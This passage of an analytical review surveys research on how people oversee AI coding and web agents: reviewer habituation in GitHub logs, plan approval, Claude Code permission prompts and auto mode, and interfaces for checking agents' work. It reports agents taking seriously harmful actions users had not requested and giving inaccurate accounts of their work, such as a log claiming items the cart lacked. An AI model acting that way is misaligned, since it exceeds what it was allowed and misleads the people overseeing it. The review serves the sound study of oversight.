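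By the same arithmetic, at least 29% reported both manual review of most code and agents that review their own work. 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects against false alarms, but a person who looks only at what the tool flags won't find the errors it missed. An agent that reviews its own code may miss errors for the same reason it made them.

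The bottleneck result suits its sponsor, CodeRabbit, and surveys from two other vendors also found the bottleneck at the stage for which the vendor has a product. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed over 1,100 developers and reported a "verification bottleneck". A survey for Undo, which works on finding the root causes of software failures, put the main bottleneck in debugging, comprehension and maintenance, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). All three findings could be right, because a developer who doesn't understand a change will struggle to review, verify and debug it. But the surveys are poor evidence about which of these problems is the worst.

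In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and only 2% said reviewing it was generally not challenging. Asked how they review it, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements and 56% said they inspect diffs. The 56% is well below LeadDev's 82%, but the surveys had different samples and questions. LeadDev's respondents described what developers do, while these developers described their own practice. Only 20% logged or audited what agents did, although 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions.

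For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Murphy-Hill and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. They found that AI-assisted authoring gave reviewers more and larger pull requests, often from developers who took too little responsibility for their own changes. People who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is evidence that AI review alone is not enough to solve the problem, though teams with the worst backlogs may have adopted it first, which would hide some of its benefit.

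### What people cannot report about themselves

Interviews are the best way to find out why somebody approved something, because it is hard to tell from a log whether a developer who glanced at a plan intended to read the code later. Surveys can also record what people consider reasonable. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on code review. In a 40-hour week that is 2.8 hours, enough to read 560 lines at the careful pace of 200 lines an hour.

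People are less reliable when reporting how often they do something. Most professionals believe they ought to review carefully, so an admission of skimming is more credible than a denial. If so, six out of ten is a minimum for the people Felder and colleagues interviewed, while the 82% in LeadDev's survey is closer to a maximum. Watching people work, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem, but a single 45-minute session can't show how the same person reviews the tenth pull request of the day.

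Developers cannot report errors that they missed and never heard about. The interviewee who lost 30 minutes found out about the skipped section only because the problem surfaced during deployment. Many developers may rarely get such feedback, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production, according to Kerner.

Without such feedback, people can be wrong about their own work. Felder and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and others in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced more security vulnerabilities but rated their code as more secure. Huang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Becker and others with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers estimated that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Three quarters of them also said they read every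 line of AI-generated code. They may well have done so, but the developers had misjudged how long their own work took, which is easy to measure.

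## What records of real reviews show

Logs avoid part of this problem because they record what people did at the time. For each review on GitHub, anyone can look up the verdict, the comments and the submission time. The log doesn't record how long the reviewer looked at the diff, so it doesn't show whether an approval without comments followed an hour of reading or none.

### Four hundred repeat reviewers

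Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same reviewers over several months to see whether they became less strict as they got used to agents. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). It contains 16,895 human reviews by 2,494 people, most of whom reviewed an agent's work only a few times. They kept the 400 people with at least ten reviews each, who wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth, and so on.

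| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers gave an approval in 28% of reviews. Most of the other 72% gave no verdict, and the same person may have approved the pull request a day later. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%.

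The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two ends of the sequence, but by less between the first and second halves of people's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often in their second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest stayed the same. Five of the 400 approved everything they reviewed, and 52 approved nothing.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in people's first half to 13.5 hours in their second. This includes time when nobody was looking at the pull request, so the increase is not evidence that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a more likely explanation.

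### Changed reviewers or changed code

General leniency does not explain why reviewers approved agents' work more often, because the approval rate for people's work fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, ten points below the rate for agents' work.

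However, this comparison uses monthly totals, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare each person with themselves. Approvals of people's work may have fallen because developers started giving routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones. Approvals would then rise for agents and fall for people even if no reviewer changed how they reviewed.

Yu and colleagues also estimated, for each reviewer, how approval depended on the number of earlier reviews and on the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers but with the date for only 46%, so they concluded that experience, rather than the passage of time, was the cause. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, which makes the two effects hard to separate, especially with a median of only 17 reviews per reviewer.

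The median size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, so shorter changes don't explain the rise in approvals. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The enrollment bug described earlier, for example, would fit on one line.

People who reviewed several agents became more lenient toward Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This makes it less likely that improvement in one agent alone raised the average. But all of them received updates during 2025, so they may all have improved.

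The biggest gap in the study is the lack of any measure of the quality of the agents' code, a lack that Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, a rise in the approval rate could reflect either better code or a less strict reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves sound work in 50% of reviews and flawed work in 10%. If 45% of the agent's work is sound, the approval rate is 28%. The rate rises to 42% if the agent improves until 80% of its work is sound and the reviewer stays as strict as before. It also rises to 42% if the agent stays the same and the reviewer begins to approve flawed work in 35% of reviews. About 5% of the approvals are for flawed work in the first case, and 46% are in the second.

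Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned to trust the agents for good reason, a growing workload pushed them toward approval, or they became habituated. Yu and colleagues favor habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

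This argument isn't convincing. In the cost-benefit model, a reviewer who expects fewer errors has good reason to read less, so justified trust also predicts fewer comments. The two measures are also mechanically linked, because an approval can be blank but a review that only comments has to contain a comment. Suppose that approvals never came with comments on specific lines, and that all other reviews averaged 1.4, both early and late. The larger share of approvals alone would then reduce comments per review from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the actual figure of 0.79. This is an extreme case, since some approvals do come with comments, but it shows that the decline in comments may add very little to the evidence from approvals.

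Workload could explain the longer delays, but delay and approval were almost uncorrelated. All three explanations remain possible, and more than one may be true. The data end in July 2025, and Claude Code accounts for less than 2% of the repeat reviewers' reviews. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the approval rates are out of date, though the tendency may not be.

### Fewer comments, but not vaguer ones

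*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers and found no decline with experience in any of four measures: how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often a comment mentioned code (such as a file or variable name), and whether it asked for something specific. The paper used these measures to check whether comments became vaguer, as might be expected if reviewers were getting careless.

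The average comment didn't get shorter either. It had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Nearly all of the first paper's drop from 18.6 to 13.5 words per review therefore comes from people writing fewer comments. The comments they did write were about as specific as before. Still, half of all comments had 11 words or fewer, which may be too short for these measures to detect a subtle decline.

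The follow-up did find a change using sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A typical reviewer's later comments were further from their earlier ones than they would have been if the comments had come in random order. Different reviewers' comments moved in different directions, so the averages stayed flat. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a drift in personal style and suggest that teams could use it to monitor habituation. But a reviewer's comments would also drift if the reviewer moved from test files to database code and stayed just as careful. The follow-up's best classifier for telling early comments from late ones scored 0.74, while always answering "late" would have scored 0.71.

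The follow-up also reports the rise in approvals, but it shares a first author, a dataset and the 400 reviewers with the earlier paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Who looks at an agent's pull request

*Habituation at the Gate* covers only pull requests that somebody reviewed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) also counted unreviewed ones. Most of their paper analyzes what developers write about code review online, but it began as a study of logs. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had pull requests by both agents and people, and retrieved the histories of 2,860 of them up to February 2026, which included more than 2.5 million pull requests.

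Agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's. In May 2025 the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents and five hours for people. By early 2026 it had risen to two or three hours for agents and about eight for people. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in the review.

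| Humans who reviewed the merged change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' pull requests get either less or more independent review than people's, depending on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as the author. If that person is the author, 25% of agents' pull requests had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as independent, and the agents' figure rises to 66%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

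Which is better depends on what the review is for. The person who invoked the agent may well spot a bug in code they didn't write, but they will find it harder to notice what their own request left out. A developer who forgot about courses without seats when asking for the enrollment feature will probably forget about them again when reviewing it. If that developer is the only reviewer, the rest of the team also doesn't learn how the change works.

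In mid-2025, people merged over half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for pull requests written by people. Agarwal and colleagues say this decline is the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. The 34.5% in the table is higher than the February figure because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight.

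The two findings can be reconciled because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues examined what people did during review. Teams may have started to review nearly every change while reading each one less closely. A project can eliminate unreviewed changes by requiring an approval before each merge, but reviewers can satisfy that rule by accepting changes blindly. The periods studied also overlap by only a few months, since AIDev ends around the time the share of unreviewed changes began to fall.

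People seem to have skipped review selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates varied only between 8% and 14%. This roughly fits the cost-benefit account, if teams thought a bad test would do less harm than a bad fix. They may have been wrong, because a bad test can let later bugs through.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

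Another set of logs seems at first to contradict the idea that people skim agents' work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. In 6,519 of them, a person was reviewing an agent's code. These conversations were 11.8% longer than those in which people reviewed each other's code, averaging about 2 comments instead of 1.76.

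Part of the difference arises because agents reply. In about two thirds of the conversations, the agent responded to the reviewer's opening remarks, and the person often replied in turn. One conversation went on for 16 turns because the agent offered to open a separate pull request but couldn't. That took up the reviewer's time but did little to check the code. The dataset also leaves out silent approvals, since a conversation exists only if somebody comments. People could therefore comment less often, as Yu and colleagues found, and still have longer exchanges when they do.

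Reviewers seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code than about people's code, and to give more instructions. On people's code, 31% of reviewers' opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. On agents' code, 17% were. The share of comments that only made a suggestion, without asking a question or pointing out a weakness, was 12% for people's code and 33% for agents' code. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the change was the main work of review, so fewer questions could mean that reviewers understand agents' code less well. It could also mean that the agent's description had already answered their questions, or that they didn't expect a useful answer from the agent.

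Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about people's code led to a change in the code, against 17.5% for agents' code. The 17.5% understates how often comments on agents' code lead to changes, because it includes only conversations that ended in a change before the agent had replied. Two thirds of conversations about agents' code went on past that point. Of the third that stopped there, about half led to a change, much the same as for people's code. In the conversations that continued, changes became less likely in later rounds, so long exchanges with an agent may not be a good use of a reviewer's time.

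### What approving a plan meant at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian has published one of the few records that follow agents' plans from approval to merge. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, an agent that Atlassian built into Jira, its task-tracking tool. The developer chooses a task, and HULA picks the files to change and writes a plan. The developer can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA writes the code once the developer approves the plan. Atlassian began introducing HULA to its own staff in July 2024 and had reached 2,600 people by mid-September. They used it on 663 tasks.

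| Step | Tasks | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Developer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Developer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

Developers approved 82% of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to a merged pull request. For three quarters of the tasks with finished code, the developer never opened a pull request, though some may have reused the code in other ways. When Atlassian surveyed 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. The others weren't necessarily dissatisfied, since they could answer "neutral", and the question was about HULA in general. Still, the 82% approval rate is hard to reconcile with the 41% agreement if approving a plan meant that the developer thought it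 was right.

An approval more likely meant that the developer wanted to go on to the next step. Developers had to approve a plan before they could see HULA's code, and the code did no harm until somebody merged it. A developer with doubts about a plan could therefore approve it just to see what HULA would write. Some of the developers Felder and colleagues interviewed gave the same reason for accepting plans they hadn't fully understood. The 82% also includes plans that developers corrected before approving, and the remaining 18% includes people who stopped using the tool. HULA ran on GPT-4, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the ambiguity of an approval doesn't depend on the model.

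Approval rates also depend on what happens if the person does nothing. According to Zhong and colleagues, authors adopted only 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An author who ignores an AI reviewer's suggestion in effect rejects it, whereas a user who ignores a permission prompt stops the work. In both cases most people do what takes the least effort, so we can't infer from the rates alone that they trust agents' commands more than agents' suggestions.

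### Approval prompts in Claude Code

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts people still see, so it excludes actions that run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these users had rules so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In the earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

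To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Unlike the GitHub logs, this study has a known number of bad items, so we can estimate how strongly an approval indicated that a command was safe. The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If they refused safe commands about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, which is 3% of the time, they approved 97% of safe ones. They were then only 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one, so their approval was almost no evidence of safety.

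Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Either habituation or the vigilance decrement would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer with access to a live database would probably be more careful, though the study didn't measure by how much. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

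Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do measure harm that got past the user. But people weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so manual approval may not explain the whole difference.

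### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's habits change with experience, at a time when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, this was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent, with a median length of about 45 seconds.)

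Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was less positive about the same figures and pointed out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because people don't interrupt an agent by reflex. But people who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Some of the increase in interruptions may therefore be objections that would otherwise have been refusals. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In 32% of the cases that Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17%, Claude was slow,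 stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have trusted the agent more than other people did from the start.

### Rotating reviewers and auditing streaks

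Yu and colleagues suggest three countermeasures but tested none of them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' pull requests. They could have a second person inspect the work whenever a reviewer approves many changes in a row. They could also show reviewers how their approval rate is changing, alongside the defects later found in the changes they approved.

Rotating reviewers makes sense if habituation is the problem. If reviewers have instead learned when they can trust an agent, rotation loses that knowledge. It may also give the work to people who know the files less well and so take longer to review them.

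Long streaks of approvals are weak evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes has a 35% chance of approving the next ten in a row. An audit that looks for such streaks would flag careful reviewers more often as the agent improves, and it would miss careless reviewers who occasionally reject a change.

A team could apply the useful part of the audit, the second inspection, to a random sample of approved changes instead of waiting for a streak. That would let the team estimate how much approved work is flawed, which the GitHub logs don't show. In the invented example above, where approvals rise from 28% to 42%, the flawed share of approved work could be 5% or 46%. Someone who carefully reread 20 approved changes would expect to find about one flawed change if the share were 5%, and about nine if it were 46%.

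## Experiments on finding errors in finished agent work

When researchers choose the work that people review, they know which outputs are wrong and can count the errors that reviewers miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent mostly looked things up on websites, so participants could check its work without reading code.

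### Supervising a web agent

The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that can browse the web, run code and work with files. The user types in a task, and the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit before work begins. During the run, the user can take over the browser, and the agent has to ask before doing anything irreversible. Several tasks can run at once.

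One panel contains the trace, which starts with the task and the plan, describes every action the agent takes, and ends with a summary labeled "Final Answer". Collapsing a step of the plan replaces its individual actions with a summary. The other panel shows the live browser and screenshots that Magentic-UI saves at regular intervals. An icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot, so a user willing to take the time can check much of the agent's account against the pages it was on.

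In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time:

- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to the cart.
- Find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and save them in an alphabetized file.
- Work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets, if they went four times a year.

Participants could change the plan, step in or try again. Working with the agent, they failed 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. These counts exclude runs that hit technical errors or the time limit.

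In the failed pizza order, the participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two. This looks like automation bias, because the participant relied on the agent's account when better evidence was easy to reach. It may also have been complacency, since two other tasks were running.

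On the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the appetizers. Only one of the ten lists was fully correct, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also accepted three incomplete lists that the agent had reached in a reasonable way, and one list with an error that the participant had noticed and didn't mind.

The aquarium task was harder to check. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

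These 16 failures in 31 attempts don't measure the share of errors people miss, because they include errors that participants saw but couldn't fix and exclude errors that participants caught and corrected along the way. In the next two studies, participants received finished runs and only had to judge whether the answer was right.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants in the first study had found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. They made each one by hand, which let them test the ideas before anyone built software to generate the displays.

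- The **flowchart** had a box for each important action and arrows for the order.
- The **citation** display explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases, which opened the supporting screenshots.
- The **specification** was a checklist of requirements that a correct answer had to meet. Below it was a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family didn't want guest passes.

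Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study. With each display, participants judged three answers, two of which were wrong, and they always had access to the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer | Times participants turned to the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s | 4 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s | 2 |
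| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s | 8 |

The percentages for the flowchart and the specification correspond to 9 and 15 wrong answers caught out of 23, a difference of only six. Each display also had its own tasks, so if one of the flowchart's two wrong answers was harder to spot, that could account for all six extra misses. People also spent longest on the specification and turned to the full trace most often when using it, so they may have caught more errors because they did more checking.

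The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly. A flowchart for the enrollment feature might show four sensible steps: count the students, count the seats, divide, and display the percentage. It would look the same with or without the bug.

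A flowchart is more useful when the agent has skipped a step. One task required the agent to check whether the writer of a review had a child, and a participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never done so.

Other participants accepted wrong answers because there was evidence for them. One wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Another pointed out that citations lead the reader along the agent's path, so the reader can check the sources it used but not the ones it never opened. This resembles the anchoring described earlier.

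Yet people also had trouble when they lost sight of the process. One participant said the context was "very torn apart" with the specification. On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four options, but the eight who ranked the options for checking put it first. The study didn't test whether the trace was actually best for checking, because nobody judged the same answers with the trace alone.

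### The same errors caught, with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption brought up the relevant part of the trace and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. The researchers again prepared the annotations by hand.

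Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5. They saw four in a copy of the standard Magentic-UI display and four in the new interface, with two wrong answers in each set. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in this table follow from the paper's accuracy percentages and average confidence ratings.

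| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

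Participants caught as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the standard trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard trace. With either display, they were about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Their approval was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, and much better evidence than approval from the Claude Code testers, who were only 1.1 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

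The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a team could have used the ratings to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, people were about equally sure of both. Even if the improvement in speed holds up, people still made the same mistakes and had fewer doubts about them.

The check marks may be part of the cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. They filled in the checklist from the agent's own trace, so any requirement the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark. In the pizza order, this would have put a check mark next to the missing item. A checklist that a separate program filled in from the cart's contents would have been much stronger evidence, but the study didn't test one.

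Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Because they could use the web, many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the two displays, since redoing the task works equally well with either. People also said they wouldn't bother to do this in everyday life, at least for low-stakes tasks.

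The earlier example of people overrating the security of code they had written with an AI assistant predates agents. It comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In an experiment by Sandoval and others from the same period, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), people who wrote C code with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than those without.

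The third study may undervalue the list of assumptions, because it used only questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong. Participants said the list would help them more in daily life. Magentic-UI seemed to assume whatever took the fewest clicks. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it assumed that the user lived in Washington. For the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it assumed that the user didn't. Someone who sees only the final price has no reason to suspect either assumption. Several participants wanted to edit the assumptions and requirements and have the agent act on the changes, much as editable plans let users do before the work starts.

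### How little 12 people can settle

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express their results in **Hedges' g**, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. For two separate groups of results, the formula is

g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4 × df − 1))

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and df is the number of results minus two. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.34, which gives 0.88. There were 22 such answers, so the correction lowers this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

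| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

(For accuracy, the paper uses a version of the formula for paired data, because every participant used both displays.)

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so "no meaningful effect on accuracy" means only that the study didn't find one. A useful improvement is still possible. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster error-finding could be due to chance. The time result also covers only the wrong answers that people caught. Across all answers, the new interface saved an average of only 12 seconds.

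There is reason to be cautious about the confidence result, because its interval barely excludes zero and treats the 22 accepted wrong answers as if they came from 22 people, although only 12 took part. This is also the only one of the paper's nine intervals that excludes zero. If the new interface had no effect and the nine results were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. The results overlap, so this figure is rough, but it is high enough that researchers should repeat the study before designers stop using check marks.

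Settling the question would take a study with more people, but still a feasible number. If a better display raised the share of wrong answers caught from this study's 54% to 70%, an experiment would need about 144 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by the standard formula. At two wrong answers per person, that is 72 participants.

The study is also limited because all its participants worked in technology and had used agents, and because the researchers tested only one agent. A finished product would have to generate the requirements, assumptions and highlights automatically, and might get some of them wrong.

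### The effort of checking

*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample but studied coding assistants instead of autonomous agents. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks. The experiment compared working without AI to three ways of using it: suggestions within the code, a chat, and a structured way of asking for help. The same model powered all three, so any differences between them came from the interface.

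Fan and colleagues measured what they call **verification load** by combining signs of checking and repair: failures, the time until the program first compiled, how much code people rewrote, how often they paused, and how often they switched between activities. AI reduced people's workload, saved time and made their programs more correct. But stress and fatigue increased from task to task, and verification load accounted for part of the increase.

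This fits the idea that reviewers wear out as they work, but the causal claim is weaker than the comparison between interfaces because the researchers could assign people to an interface but not to a level of verification load. A person who struggles with a task will have more failures and pauses, and probably more stress, whether or not they check the AI's work carefully. The tasks were also short, and nearly all of the data came from a single session. If checking does tire people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, who judged eight answers in an hour, may have caught more errors than they would have at the end of a working day.

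In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the mental load of understanding code for every program size and experience level. People still had to understand the code, and also had to deal with the assistant and compare its explanations with their own. People who knew Java better read more efficiently without AI, but the assistant added just as much to their load.

This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, who found that AI reduced workload. The kind of task may explain the difference. An assistant can take over part of the work of writing a program, but reviewing one is mostly a matter of understanding it, which the person still has to do.

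### More correct work, less understanding

People can also get better results from an agent while understanding them less. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot to complete programming tasks with Copilot and, separately, with OpenHands. Copilot at the time mainly suggested code and answered questions, while OpenHands is an agent that edits files, runs code and fixes its own mistakes. Most of the students had several years of professional programming experience, but none had used a coding agent before. They had 40 minutes with each tool, and existing agents had failed to solve the tasks on their own.

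With Copilot, 25% of the solutions were correct, compared with 60% with the agent. People who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Including the time when the agent was working, the average with the agent was 27.9 minutes, so it saved people effort but didn't help them finish sooner. The comparison of times is shaky because only 5 of the 20 people using Copilot and 12 of the 20 using the agent succeeded.

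Participants said the agent took less mental effort and let them do things they couldn't have done before, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. On a scale where 1 strongly favored Copilot and 5 strongly favored the agent, the average for understanding was 2.45. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The ratings also reflect how well participants thought they understood the code, since nobody tested them on it.

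Participants' messages to the agent make the result more believable. One participant asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another wrote that they had not expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. Participants always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they tended to ask the agent to run it and then explain its changes, so much of what they knew about the work came from the agent's account. Some said the agent was hard to control or that its changes seemed hidden.

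Whether poor understanding matters depends on what happens to the code. The students were done once they handed in their solutions, so it didn't hurt them. A team that has to maintain the same code for years would need somebody who understands it, even if all of it is correct. Doing more of the work by hand, including the tedious parts, seems to help people understand the code. One participant said that Copilot's "bad code and errors" had helped them understand the changes.

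## Experiments on approving a plan before the agent acts

In the experiments so far, people judged work an agent had already done, whereas in plan mode they have only the plan to judge. Approving the plan lets the agent start but may not improve the finished work.

### The case for reading the plan first

A developer can read a one-page plan in a few minutes, but reviewing the resulting diff may take hours. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the developer can correct a sentence in the plan instead of reading the wrong code, discarding it and waiting for a new version. One of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had started without plans and got "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Others skipped planning for small changes because it could slow them down.

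*Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, a blog post from HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for such agents, describes how a team came to rely on written specifications over about eight weeks. Its author had found that carefully reading 2,000 lines of complex Go code every few days (ten hours of reading at 200 lines an hour) was unsustainable. The author stopped reading every line of code but kept reading the tests, and once shipped six pull requests in a day. That is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many errors got through.

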